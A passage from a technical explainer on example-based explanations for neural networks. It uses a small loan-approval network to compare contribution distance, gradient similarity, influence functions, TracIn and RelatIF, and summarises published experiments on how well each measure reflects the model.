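| | 2 h1 | 0.1 h2 | Distance from q | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 4.0 | 0.10 | | approve |
| C | 4.0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | approve |
| B | 2.4 | 0.10 | 1.60 | deny |
| A | 2.0 | 0.15 | 2.00 | deny |

An approved file, C, now comes first without a filter on predictions. C is close to q because income exceeds debt by two units in both, and h1 measures that difference. The large gap between their debts still appears in h2, but the output weight reduces it to 0.2. Rescaling h2 reordered the files under latent distance, but it changes nothing in this table.

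The choice of measure also affects the counterfactual. A was the nearest unlike neighbour under raw distance and both kinds of input weights, but now B is. An applicant who sees A learns that a slightly lower income together with a slightly higher debt would have led to a denial, while B suggests that a lower income alone would have been enough. B also differs from q by 4 on x3, and the applicant cannot tell from the example that this difference should be ignored.

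Contributions from the last hidden layer add up to the score, apart from a constant, so two applications with similar contributions have similar scores. With m contributions, the scores differ by at most √m times the distance between the two sets of contributions. Here m = 2 and the score of q is 1.1 above the threshold, so the network approves every application within 1.1/√2 = 0.78 of q. C is well inside that radius.

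Two applicants can have the same score and still be far apart under this measure, so it does not reduce to a comparison of scores. The applicant with a debt of 41 has the same score as q, but the contributions are (0, 4.1) instead of (4, 0.1). The distance between them is 5.66, so the search would return this applicant last of the four.

Contribution distance can still differ between networks that compute the same function. Suppose we replace h1 with N identical copies and divide its output weight equally among them. All scores stay the same, but the distance from q to B shrinks to 1.6/√N, while the distance to C remains 0.20. With more than 64 copies, B would be closer to q than C. That is an extreme change to a network with two hidden units, but large networks often contain many units that respond to much the same thing.

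### Whether the neighbours agree with the network

Kenny and Keane judged each weighting method by its *agreement*, the proportion of test inputs for which the k-NN search and the network make the same prediction. They first removed the training examples that the network misclassified, so that every remaining label matched the network's prediction. Agreement was lower when they kept those examples, but the ranking of the methods did not noticeably change.

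They trained networks with one hidden layer on seven datasets. Three have more than two classes and cover positions from the game Connect-4, thyroid disease and nursery-school applications. The other four have two classes and cover income, credit default, bank marketing and breast cancer. Along with sensitivity, they tested two other global methods. *Perturbation* raises and lowers each feature by up to 20% and measures the effect on the output. *Connection weights* multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products. This method ignores ReLU, so for the loan network it gives 2, −1.9 and 0, the same as the coefficients near q.

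Averaging their results separately for the two groups of datasets shows where COLE gained most:

| Method | Three multi-class datasets | Four two-class datasets | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted inputs | 0.863 | 0.947 | 0.911 |
| Sensitivity | 0.933 | 0.952 | 0.944 |
| Perturbation | 0.926 | 0.966 | 0.949 |
| Connection weights | not tested | 0.954 | |
| Local linear model | 0.898 | 0.960 | 0.933 |
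| COLE with LRP | 0.994 | 0.967 | 0.979 |
| COLE with Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| COLE with DeepLIFT | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.990 |

Kenny and Keane conclude that local methods outperform global ones on average. But the local linear model (Nugent and Cunningham's method, implemented with LIME) scored below both sensitivity and perturbation over the seven datasets. The gain came from using contributions, and it was much smaller with two classes, where COLE with DeepLIFT beat perturbation by less than two percentage points.

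They then compared activations with contributions in image classifiers, using DeepLIFT and a single nearest neighbour. The search took place in a layer of 128 or 1,000 latent features:

| Dataset and network | Activations | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 128 features | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 128 features | 0.952 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, 128 features | 0.811 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 features | 0.783 | 1.000 |
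| CIFAR-10, features from a large pretrained network | 0.705 | 0.984 |

Preparing the contributions for 60,000 CIFAR-10 images took just under two hours on a laptop. After that, a query took less than 30 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing the query's own contributions.

The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because of how COLE handles networks with one output per class. For each example, it computes the contributions to the class the network predicts. Examples with different predicted classes therefore have contributions to different outputs, so their vectors can be far apart even when the network processes them in almost the same way.

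A network has two hidden units, h1 and h2, which are the scores for the first and second classes. The query has activations (1.1, 1.0), so the network predicts the first class. Training example A has activations (1.0, 1.1) and is only 0.14 from the query, but it belongs to the second class. Training example B has activations (2.5, 1.0) and is 1.40 away, but it belongs to the first class. If we instead compare each activation's contribution to the predicted class, the query becomes (1.1, 0), A becomes (0, 1.1) and B becomes (2.5, 0). A is then 1.56 from the query and B is still 1.40 away, so B is now the nearer example.

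Keane and colleagues say an advantage of contributions is that they find neighbours with the same predicted class and similarly important features. Agreement tests only whether the class is the same. A search that returned random training examples from the predicted class would score a perfect 1.000 in these experiments without finding anything relevant to the query. Kenny (2022) claims in *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* that twin systems have the highest fidelity of the methods compared. The experiments support that claim if fidelity means agreement, but they do not show that COLE picks the right examples within a class.

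Computing every example's contributions to the class predicted for the query would avoid the jump between classes. In the small network above, the near example would come first again, at a distance of 0.1, and the loan officer's question of whether the neighbour must share the prediction would again be a separate decision. The choice of class matters most for counterfactuals, which by definition come from another class. For an image of a 4, Kenny and Keane's system found a 9 as the nearest unlike neighbour by comparing contributions to "4" with contributions to "9".

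They suggest that the two digits differ in the gap at the top of the 4. To show this, they use a *feature activation map*, which highlights the part of each image that most activates the latent feature with the largest contribution. The map shows the viewer one way in which the query and its neighbours are alike. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) objects that such maps work only with certain architectures and cannot isolate several features separately. When that paper appeared, nobody had tested the maps in a user study.

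### Combining weights with a latent projection

Contributions in a hidden layer combine a representation with a weighting, so they fit the general formula ‖w(x) ⊙ φ(x) − w(x′) ⊙ φ(x′)‖, where φ(x) is the activations and w(x) is the local weights. Xplique computes them by splitting the model at a chosen layer. The first part maps an input to its activations, and the second part, from that layer to the output, determines the weights.

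In the ResNet50 example, DEEL weights the activations of the final convolutional block by the gradients of the output with respect to them. For the loan network, the gradient with respect to (h1, h2) is (2, 0.1). Multiplying it by the activations gives the contributions in the table above.

Poché and colleagues report that Kenny and Keane adopted this product of gradient and features in 2021 for networks with non-linear outputs. It is called the Hadamard product, the mathematical term for multiplying two vectors entry by entry. When rescaling makes an activation in a ReLU network larger, the gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the product stays the same in any layer, not just the last.

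Xplique offers three ready-made projections:

- The *latent space projection* uses activations without weights.
- The *attribution projection* takes its weights from an attribution method that the user chooses.
- The *Hadamard projection* uses the gradient.

The last two both serve as versions of COLE, but their settings can change the result. By default, the attribution projection does not split the model, so it works on raw inputs. In the loan example, this setting determines whether C ranks last or first.

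The general formula multiplies each feature by its weight, which is correct when the weight is a gradient. The output of Integrated Gradients already includes the feature's value, so using it as a weight would count that value twice. If the weights keep only the size of the gradient, as many saliency maps do, the search ignores whether a feature raises or lowers the score. An activation of 2 that raises one applicant's score and lowers another's by the same amount would look the same in both.

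### When the attributions are wrong

Errors in attributions carry over to any search based on them. If an attribution method gives a high score to a feature that the model barely uses, the search will look for examples that match on that feature. Fel and colleagues question whether attribution methods capture what happens inside a deep network at all. Poché and colleagues cite this work and think the same doubt applies to weighting schemes for examples.

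Many attribution methods guarantee that the scores add up to the prediction, but this does not necessarily mean that the scores are correct. Ahmed and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to features, on their flight-delay model. Over 158,147 test cases, SHAP's scores for the 42 features added up to the predicted delay with an average error of about three millionths of a minute, while LIME's total was off by 8.62 minutes on average.

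But SHAP and LIME did about equally well when Ahmed and colleagues compared their feature rankings with the k-NN model's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, SHAP scored 0.81 and LIME 0.82. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the results do not support calling either set of attributions valid. The comparison could hardly have shown that they were valid, since the reference ranking came from a different model. SHAP's exact total is not independent evidence of validity either, because the method enforces that total.

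The loan network is small enough to show the problem without a reference model. Three ways of attributing the score of q to its raw inputs give three different answers:

| Method | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 6.0 | −1.9 | 1.38 | 1.60 | 5.52 |
| Shapley value | 5.0 | −0.9 | 1.57 | 1.60 | 2.69 |
| Setting the feature to 0 | 4.0 | −1.9 | 2.21 | 1.60 | 3.80 |

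The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the score from adding it, taken over every order in which the features can be added to an empty form. Adding income first raises the score from 0 to 6. Adding it after debt raises the score from 0.1 to 4.1, so the average increase is 5. The Shapley values and the Integrated Gradients values both add up to the correct score of 4.1, but they differ by one point for each feature. The results of all three methods follow directly from the network's equations, so none of the differences comes from a poor approximation.

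The nearest file is A under the first two methods and B under the third. The network is the same each time, so whoever chose the attribution method has partly chosen the explanation. One can defend all three methods on the grounds that they measure different things, such as what happens to the score without any income and what income adds to it on average. But then the loan officer needs to know what the search measured, and can't tell from two or three retrieved files.

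In the hidden layer, the score is a plain weighted sum, so all three methods give the same contributions, 2 h1 and 0.1 h2. When a network's last hidden layer feeds the output linearly, COLE needs no approximation in that layer, and the objection has little force against it. But COLE then covers only the final step and doesn't explain how the inputs produced the activations, which is most of the computation in a deep network. If several non-linear layers follow the chosen one, as in Kenny and Keane's image classifiers, the method again depends on an attribution technique such as DeepLIFT.

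Some errors in the attributions also cancel, because the search uses only the differences between attributions. Integrated Gradients scores, for example, depend on the reference input. Within the region where the loan network is linear, changing the reference shifts the scores of q and all three files by the same amount, so the distances don't change.

Kenny and Keane found that agreement was between 0.979 and 0.990 whichever of the three attribution methods COLE used. This is further evidence that the choice of attribution method is harmless, but it is not conclusive, because two methods can retrieve different examples from the right class.

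A more radical response is to build networks that are easier to attribute. *B-cos Networks* replaces the usual layers with a transform designed so that, for a given input, a single linear transform can faithfully summarise any sequence of them. A plain convolutional network built this way performed competitively on CIFAR-10. An exact linear summary is not enough by itself. The loan network also has one near q, 2 x1 − 1.9 x2, and the three methods still disagree about its inputs. B-cos networks also use training to align the weights with patterns in the input that matter for the task, which makes the summary meaningful to look at. Like other models that are explainable by design, they cannot help a bank explain a network it already uses.

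## Comparing parameter gradients and weighting training examples

Comparing contributions in the last hidden layer ranks C first, but it covers only the final step of the computation and still requires choosing a layer. Charpiat and colleagues avoid that choice by varying the parameters instead of the input. They define two inputs as similar if a parameter change that alters the output for one also alters it for the other. If training could change one applicant's score without changing the other's, the network can tell the two applicants apart.

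### One step on the query

Let ∇f(x) be the parameter gradient, the vector of derivatives of the score f(x) with respect to every parameter. The shortest parameter step that raises the score of x by a small amount ε is

δθ = ε ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

A small step changes any score by roughly the inner product of that input's gradient with the step. For x itself this gives ε, as intended. For another input x′ it gives

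change in f(x′) ≈ ε × ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

The factor after ε is the similarity, which is not symmetric because its denominator contains only the gradient of the input whose score we change. In the loan network, raising the score of q by 0.10 raises C by 0.18, A by 0.09 and B by 0.08, but raising C by 0.10 raises q by only 0.05. Charpiat and colleagues therefore also define two symmetric versions: the plain inner product k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) and the cosine of the two gradients.

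### A weighted sum over activations

The derivative of the score with respect to a weight is a product of two numbers. One is the activation that passes through the weight, and the other is the effect on the score of the unit that receives it. For the weight that connects x1 to h1, the derivative is 2 x1, since one unit of h1 adds 2 to the score. The inner product of two gradients is therefore

k(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ(x, x′) aᵢ(x) aᵢ(x′), with λᵢ(x, x′) = Σⱼ sⱼ(x) sⱼ(x′).

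The sum covers every activation aᵢ, including the raw inputs, and every unit j that receives aᵢ. The factor sⱼ is the effect of unit j on the output. The measure represents each input by its activations in every layer, weighted by their effect on the output, so it combines both earlier remedies. A perceptual loss leads to a similar sum, but a person has to pick a fixed weight for each layer.

For q and the three files, both hidden units are active. Each raw input then has the weight 2 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 4.01, and each hidden activation has the weight 1:

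| | Part from raw inputs | Part from hidden layer | Inner product with q | Gradient length | Cosine with q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 40.10 | 5.00 | 45.10 | 6.72 | 1 |
| A | 36.09 | 3.50 | 39.59 | 6.11 | 0.965 |
| B | 30.48 | 3.40 | 33.88 | 9.49 | 0.532 |
| C | 72.18 | 7.00 | 79.18 | 12.22 | 0.965 |

The measure also separates q from the applicant with a debt of 41. The two have the same score, but their gradients have a cosine of only 0.15.

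A and C tie because every input in C is twice the corresponding one in A. Without biases, doubling the inputs doubles every activation, so the two gradients differ only in length. The cosine between A and C is therefore exactly 1, although their scores are 2.15 and 4.3. The paper's result that a cosine of 1 implies equal outputs doesn't apply here, because its proof needs a bias on the output unit. The derivative with respect to that bias is always 1, so two gradients that point in the same direction must also have the same length. If we give all three units a bias of 0, the scores stay the same but the cosines become 0.968 for A, 0.957 for C and 0.564 for B. This breaks the tie and makes A, which the model denies, the nearest file.

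Charpiat and colleagues also prove that, in a network that uses each parameter in only one place, if two inputs have equal gradients, all the activations that can affect the output are equal too. A convolutional network reuses its parameters across the image, so each entry of the gradient sums contributions from many positions. Two photographs with the same object in different places can therefore have similar gradients, much as they can have similar activations after average pooling.

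### What the network could still learn

B has a low cosine with q because of x3, which has no effect on any score. Without x3, the cosine would be 0.992, the highest of the three. The weights on x3 are 0, but their derivatives are not, because the hidden units they feed affect the score. These derivatives make up 71% of the squared length of B's gradient. A training step on B would therefore mostly change the weights on x3 so that the network uses it, which would not change q's score because q's x3 is 0.

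Comparing gradients thus measures how easily further training could separate two inputs, not whether the present network treats them alike. An applicant who asks about a decision is asking about the present network, which treats B and q alike except for the difference in income. The gradient comparison is relevant to a bank that wants to know which old files could have raised or lowered a score during training.

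A contribution multiplies an activation by its weight and by the effect of the receiving unit. A gradient leaves out only the weight, so multiplying each entry of the gradient by its parameter would remove x3 again.

Because x3 affects the cosine, its units do too. If the bank recorded x3 in a unit ten times larger, B would have 0.4 in that column instead of 4. No weight would need to change, because the weights on x3 are 0, but the cosine of B would rise to 0.980 and B would become the nearest file. Rescaling a hidden unit also changes the cosines. If we multiply h1 by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, all scores stay the same, but the cosines become 0.997 for B and 0.995 for A and C.

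Both changes look like the faults of raw and latent distance, but they are easier to defend here because gradient descent itself depends on these scales. It adjusts a weight faster when the numbers passing through it are large, so two networks with the same scores but different scales would learn differently from the same file. Charpiat and colleagues note that natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the outputs, would remove this dependence.

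### Errors that cancel among neighbours

Charpiat and colleagues estimate how many neighbours an image has in their satellite network by adding up the cosines between its gradient and those of all the training images. This takes only two passes over the data. The first sums the normalised gradients, and the second takes the inner product of each input's normalised gradient with that sum.

The inner product also explains how the network averaged out errors in its labels. When training has reached a minimum of the squared loss, the total gradient is zero: Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ) = 0, where yⱼ is the label. Taking the inner product with the gradient of any training input xᵢ gives

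Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) k(xⱼ, xᵢ) = 0.

When the prediction errors are weighted by this similarity to any one training example, they cancel out. This property, which raw distance lacks, is the best argument for the measure, because it shows that the kernel follows from the training condition and nobody has to choose it.

Charpiat and colleagues use the similarities to estimate that the averaging reduced the label noise to about 2% of its original size. A prediction can also differ from the average prediction in its neighbourhood, which adds an error they estimate at 4.4 pixels on average, close to the median error they observed after the last round. The retrieved neighbours usually showed similar buildings and vegetation, but sometimes the researchers could not see why the network would treat two images as alike.

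### The neural tangent kernel

The same inner product is central to the theory of how networks learn. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave it that name and showed that it governs training by gradient descent. One small step on the average loss of n training examples, with step size η, changes the score of q by about

−(η/n) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ k(xᵢ, q),

where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to its score. Each example pushes q by an amount that depends on its own error and on its similarity to q. At every moment of training, then, the effects have the form of an example weight times a kernel, which Tsai and colleagues derived from axioms.

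The kernel changes as the parameters change. Jacot and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, it stays constant during training and depends only on the depth of the network, the non-linear function and the spread of the initial parameters. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the output of a very wide network therefore approaches that of a kernel method, which is far easier to analyse.

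A constant kernel is convenient for theory but awkward for explanation, because it ranks the training examples in the same order before and after training, whatever their labels. In the infinite-width limit, the output gradients would therefore tell us about the architecture but nothing about what the network learned, which was the complaint about raw distance. The kernel can reflect the trained model only because real networks have finite width. In deletion experiments by Tsai and colleagues, the trained network's kernel did better than the untrained network's on all four datasets.

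### The prediction error as an example weight

So far the gradients have been those of the score. Most methods in this family use the gradient of the loss, which also involves the label. Suppose the loan network was trained with logistic loss. It turns the score into a probability of approval, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(f − 3)), and the loss is −log p for an approved file and −log(1 − p) for a denied one. With y = 1 for "approve" and y = 0 for "deny", the gradient of the loss is

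∇ℓ = (p − y) ∇f.

The loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the prediction error. For a training file i and the query, the inner product of the loss gradients is therefore (pᵢ − yᵢ)(p_q − y_q) k(xᵢ, q). The query's error is the same in every comparison, so only the training file's error varies, and it acts as an example weight because it does not depend on the query.

A new applicant has no label yet. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, use the predicted class instead, which for q is "approve":

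| | y | p | p − y | Inner product with q | Cosine with q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 1 | 0.750 | −0.250 | 2.8 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0.299 | 0.299 | −3.0 | −0.965 |
| B | 0 | 0.378 | 0.378 | −3.2 | −0.532 |
| C | 1 | 0.786 | −0.214 | 4.2 | 0.965 |

C now comes first without a filter on predictions. It was tied with A before, but their products now have opposite signs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a positive product means a training step on the example would reduce the loss on the query, and a negative product means the step would increase it. Another step on C would make the network more confident in approving q, while a step on A or B would make it less confident.

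Hanawa and colleagues credit the loss-gradient version to Charpiat and colleagues, who actually argue against it. They object first that the loss is part of the training procedure, not the network. Second, the errors that remain at the end of training are largely label noise that the network could not fit, so they point in random directions. For the satellite images, multiplying by such an error would have distorted a useful similarity.

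### Representer points, influence functions and TracIn

Tsai and colleagues show that several established methods follow the same scheme and differ in their choice of kernel and weight:

| Method | Kernel | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Representer points | inner product of last-hidden-layer activations | error of a refitted last layer |
| Influence functions | inner product of output gradients, adjusted by the inverse Hessian | error of the trained network |
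| TracInCP | inner product of output gradients at each saved stage | error at that stage times the step size |

*Representer points* refit the last layer to reproduce the network's outputs, with a penalty (λ/2)‖v‖² on its weight vector v. At the minimum, the derivative of the average loss plus the penalty is zero, which gives λv = −(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ hᵢ, where hᵢ holds the last-layer activations of example i. The refitted score of q is then

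v·h(q) = Σᵢ [−ℓ′ᵢ / (nλ)] × [hᵢ·h(q)].

The score is an exact sum of weights times similarities, so these effects satisfy the efficiency axiom for the refitted network. That network can differ from the original unless the bank used the same penalty from the start. The kernel is also the latent similarity discussed earlier, so it depends on the scale of the hidden units. Poché and colleagues also report that the method explains the predicted class more than the individual prediction.

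*Influence functions* approximate leave-one-out retraining. They come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang popularised them in machine learning in 2017. Suppose we increase the weight of training example i in the average loss by a small ε. Setting the new total gradient to zero shows that the parameters move by about −εH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The loss on the query then changes by

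−ε ∇ℓ_qᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

and removing the example amounts to setting ε = −1/n.

The Hessian H measures how sharply the training loss rises when the parameters move in a given direction. Multiplying by its inverse therefore shrinks the parts of a gradient that lie along directions the other training examples constrain tightly, and enlarges the parts along directions they constrain weakly. If H can be inverted, this also makes the result independent of units, because recording x3 in a larger unit would change the gradients and the Hessian in ways that cancel.

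The approximation can be poor for an example that is unlike the rest. In the earlier regression with two training points, removing the second point lowered the prediction at x = 10 by 4. This is the kernel value, 4, multiplied by the weight eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), which is 1. Influence functions omit the denominator, so the weight is just the error, 0.2, and the predicted drop is only 0.8. With thousands of similar points, hᵢ would be close to 0 and the two results would nearly agree.

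The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its minimum, but neither usually holds for deep networks. Poché and colleagues cite work that found the estimates fragile for this reason. They also cite a defence by Bae and colleagues, who argue that influence functions approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly how the network would respond if training continued without the example while the parameters and the other predictions were kept near their current values. On this view the estimates are meaningful, but they do not show what a network trained from scratch without the example would predict.

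*TracIn* gives up the question of what would happen without the example. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the methods before it define influence through changes to the training set, whereas TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the parameters over time. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start with an ideal version for training that uses one example at a time:

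1. Before each step, record the loss on the query.
2. Take the training step and record the loss again.
3. Credit the reduction to the example used in that step.
4. Add up the credits of each example over the whole of training.

The credits of all the examples add up to the reduction in the query's loss since training began. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive total credit "proponents" and those with negative total credit "opponents".

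The ideal version requires knowing the query during training, and real training uses batches of examples, with no obvious way to divide the credit. TracIn therefore replaces each reduction with its first-order approximation, η ∇ℓ(z)·∇ℓ(z′), where z is the training example and z′ the query. In a test on handwritten digits, the approximate and actual changes had a correlation of 0.978. TracInCP then computes the product only at saved stages of training, known as checkpoints:

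TracInCP(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)·∇ℓ(θₜ, z′).

The scores depend on which checkpoints are used. Towards the end of training, the losses flatten and the gradients become small, and a single checkpoint from the middle matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. When Pruthi and colleagues looked for mislabelled photographs in CIFAR-10, they found more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one, probably because the network learned these classes at different times.

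TracIn avoids leave-one-out retraining's problem with duplicates, because each copy gets credit for the steps that used it. But TracInCP can score an example whether or not training used it. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that one can apply the formula to an example outside the training set and read the result as the influence it would have had at those checkpoints. The score then measures similarity weighted by error and doesn't reflect any training on the example.

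### Why long gradients win

Suppose the training set also contains file D = (4, 3.9, 20), labelled "approve". Its income barely exceeds its debt, and its x3 is very large. Its hidden activations are 0.1 and 3.9, so the network gives it a score of 0.59 and would deny it.

D resembles q very little. The cosine between its loss gradient and q's is 0.24, compared with 0.965 for C. Yet the inner product with q's gradient is 15.6 for D and 4.2 for C, so a search by inner product would return D as the example to explain why the bank approved q. An exact copy of q in the training set would score only 2.8.

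The reason is that an inner product is the cosine multiplied by both lengths. The loss gradient of D is 38.3 long and that of C is 2.6. The error of D is 0.92 instead of 0.21, and its output gradient is also more than three times as long, mostly because of x3. Hanawa and colleagues give a condition under which a bad example j beats a good example i, whatever the direction of the good one:

‖gᵢ‖ < ‖gⱼ‖ cos(g_q, gⱼ),

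where g is the loss gradient. For D the right-hand side is 9.3, so no file with a shorter gradient than that can come ahead of it. A very long gradient needs only a slightly positive cosine to win. The same reasoning applies to influence functions once the inverse Hessian is part of the inner product.

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that TracIn overestimates the influence of outliers with large gradients. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) used influence functions to find the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Only 4,869 different images appeared in these lists, out of a possible 50,000. The network gave these images' labels an average probability of 0.511, so many were images it misclassified or classified with low confidence.

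Long gradients are useful for finding errors in the data. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and ranked all the images by their influence on themselves, which at a single checkpoint is proportional to the squared length of the loss gradient. The first fifth of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. In the loan example, D would top such a list, and whoever checks it may well find that its label is a mistake, but this would not help an applicant who wants to know about q.

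### Dividing by the length

The simplest remedy is to rank by cosine, which puts C first at 0.965, followed by D at 0.24, B at −0.53 and A at −0.965.

RelatIF arrives at a similar answer from a different question. Barshan and colleagues ask which training example, if we changed its weight, would affect the query's loss most for a fixed amount of change to the model as a whole. If the parameters may move by at most δ, the weight of example i can change by at most δ / ‖H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ‖. Multiplying this by the influence of the example and dropping the constant gives

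|influence of i on q| / ‖H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ‖.

One method ranks examples for a given query by the size of the cosine between the query's gradient and the parameter change that each example causes. A second version limits the expected squared change in the loss by dividing the influence of example i on query q by the square root of i's influence on itself. This is also a cosine, but it measures angles using the Hessian or a related matrix, the Fisher information. Only the second version is unaffected by rescaling the parameters.

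In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the lists from RelatIF contained about 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.928. Barshan and colleagues also retrained a digit classifier without the top example for each of 100 test images. Removing the examples chosen by RelatIF changed the model about a tenth as much as removing those chosen by influence functions. RelatIF is designed to choose examples with a small global effect, so this result confirms that it works as intended but doesn't show that its explanations are better.

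Normalising the gradients gives a better measure of similarity, but the measure no longer shows how strongly each example acted on the model. In the loan network, the prediction error multiplies the whole gradient of a file, so dividing the gradient by its length cancels the size of the error and leaves only its sign. The loss-gradient cosines of A, B and C therefore equal the output-gradient cosines up to a sign. An example that the network fits almost perfectly can now rank first, even though a further training step on it would hardly change q.

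### Why the error term favours the same class

With more than two classes, the prediction error is a vector, and its direction survives the normalisation. Hanawa and colleagues work this out for logistic regression, where the model computes one weighted sum of the inputs per class and turns the sums into probabilities. Let r be the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector that has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of class c is r_c x, so the inner product for two examples is

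Σ_c (r_c x)·(r′_c x′) = (r·r′)(x·x′).

Dividing by the lengths gives

cosine of the loss gradients = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′).

The second factor compares the inputs, which in a linear model are also the last representation. In a deep network with a linear last layer, that layer's gradient factorises the same way, with the last hidden activations in place of x.

The first factor compares the errors. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the entry of r for the labelled class is at most 0 and the other entries are at least 0. If two examples have the same label, every product r_c r′_c is therefore at least 0, and so is the cosine. If the labels differ, the products for those two classes are at most 0.

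Suppose the query has probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes, and we label it with the first. Its error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training example of the first class with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has the error (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and the cosine between the two errors is 0.98. An example of the second class with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has the error (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and its cosine with the query's error is −0.79. This factor alone is enough to lower the ranking of most examples from other classes.

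Cosine similarity does not exclude examples whose labels differ from the query's. Suppose the network gives the third class a probability of 0.3 both for a query of the first class, with the error (−0.3, 0, 0.3), and for an example of the second class, with the error (0, −0.3, 0.3). The cosine between these errors is 0.5. A training step on either one would train the network to predict the third class less often.

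The cosine ranking also favors examples with the same label, rather than the same prediction. D comes second because its label is "approve", although the network would deny it. A loan officer who showed q's applicant the two nearest files would therefore include one on which the model makes the opposite decision.

Within a class, the errors are of little use for identifying relevant examples. When Hanawa and colleagues divided each class of a deep network into hidden subclasses, selecting examples by the error term alone found the right subclass about as often as chance. Relevant examples within a class therefore have to be identified by comparing the inputs or activations. As with COLE, a high rate of matching classes is thus partly a result of how the measure is defined.

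For a network with several outputs, Charpiat and colleagues compute the inner product of each output's gradient at x with each output's gradient at x′, normalise the resulting matrix, and average its diagonal. This measure doesn't use labels, so a search that needs examples of a matching class has to filter by class.

### The size of the gradients

A gradient has one entry for every parameter, so the loan network produces eight numbers per file instead of two hidden activations. Savushkin, Benkovich and Golubev (2020) point out in *Neural Random Projection* that with several outputs, the number of entries is multiplied by the number of outputs, and that every query needs a backward pass as well as a forward one. One of the image classifiers that Hanawa and colleagues used has 2.2 million parameters. At four bytes per number, storing one loss gradient for each of its 5,000 training images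 would take 44 gigabytes.

Pruthi and colleagues use random projections to compress the gradients into much shorter vectors with approximately the same inner products. Savushkin and colleagues compare last-layer activations instead of gradients, after changing the training procedure so that this layer loses less information about the input.

The most common shortcut is to use only the gradient of the last layer, as Pruthi and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. This makes the Hessian small enough to compute. But the last layer's gradient is just the prediction error times the last hidden activations, so using it alone removes what distinguished gradients from latent similarity. For the loan files, the cosines are again those of the hidden layer, apart from their signs, with B highest and A and C tied. C still ranks first when the signs of the errors are included, but only because A and B have the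 label "deny".

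## Testing whether a similarity measure reflects the model

The measures described so far rank the loan files in different orders, and a handful of files is too few to show which order to trust. Hanawa and colleagues ran three tests on 14 measures, using real data. They call the tests minimal requirements, meaning that failing one counts against a measure but passing all three does not prove that it is good.

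They used six datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10), questions sorted by the kind of answer they ask for (TREC), news articles sorted by topic (AGNews), and two tables of numerical features (Vehicle and Segment). On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a small deep network. For CIFAR-10 they added a larger network, MobileNetV2, which makes 13 models. For each model they repeated this procedure ten times:

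1. Train the model on part of the training data, between 5% and 50% depending on the dataset.
2. Draw 500 test inputs at random to serve as queries.
3. Score every training example from step 1 against every query.
4. Apply the test to the scores.

### Replacing the trained model with a random one

The *model randomization test*, which comes from research on attributions, compares the trained model's ranking of the training examples with the ranking from a model whose parameters are random. The two models reach their predictions in different ways, so a measure that reflects the model should rank the examples differently. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement. For n examples without ties it is

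ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an example's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0.

Suppose the loan network's hidden units, with random parameters, are h1 = ReLU(x3 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x3). The latent vectors are then (0, 3) for q, (0, 2.5) for A, (3, 6.2) for B and (0, 5) for C, so latent distance ranks the files A, C, B. In the trained network the order was B, A, C. The ranks differ by 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / 24 = −0.5. Raw distance ranks the files A, C, B for both networks, so its ρ is 1. With three files, ρ can take only four values, so −0.5 is weak evidence. The real test averages over many queries and ranks hundreds or thousands of examples for each.

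Hanawa and colleagues counted a measure as failing if its correlation exceeded 0.7 on any dataset. Raw distance necessarily failed on all of them. For the cosine of the loss gradients, the correlation stayed between −0.07 and 0.04. For cosine similarity in the last hidden layer, it was close to 0 on most datasets but reached 0.60 on Segment, so this measure would have failed under a stricter limit of 0.5. When they joined the activations of all hidden layers into one vector, the correlation was only 0.02 and 0.09 for the two CIFAR-10 networks but 0.78 on MNIST.

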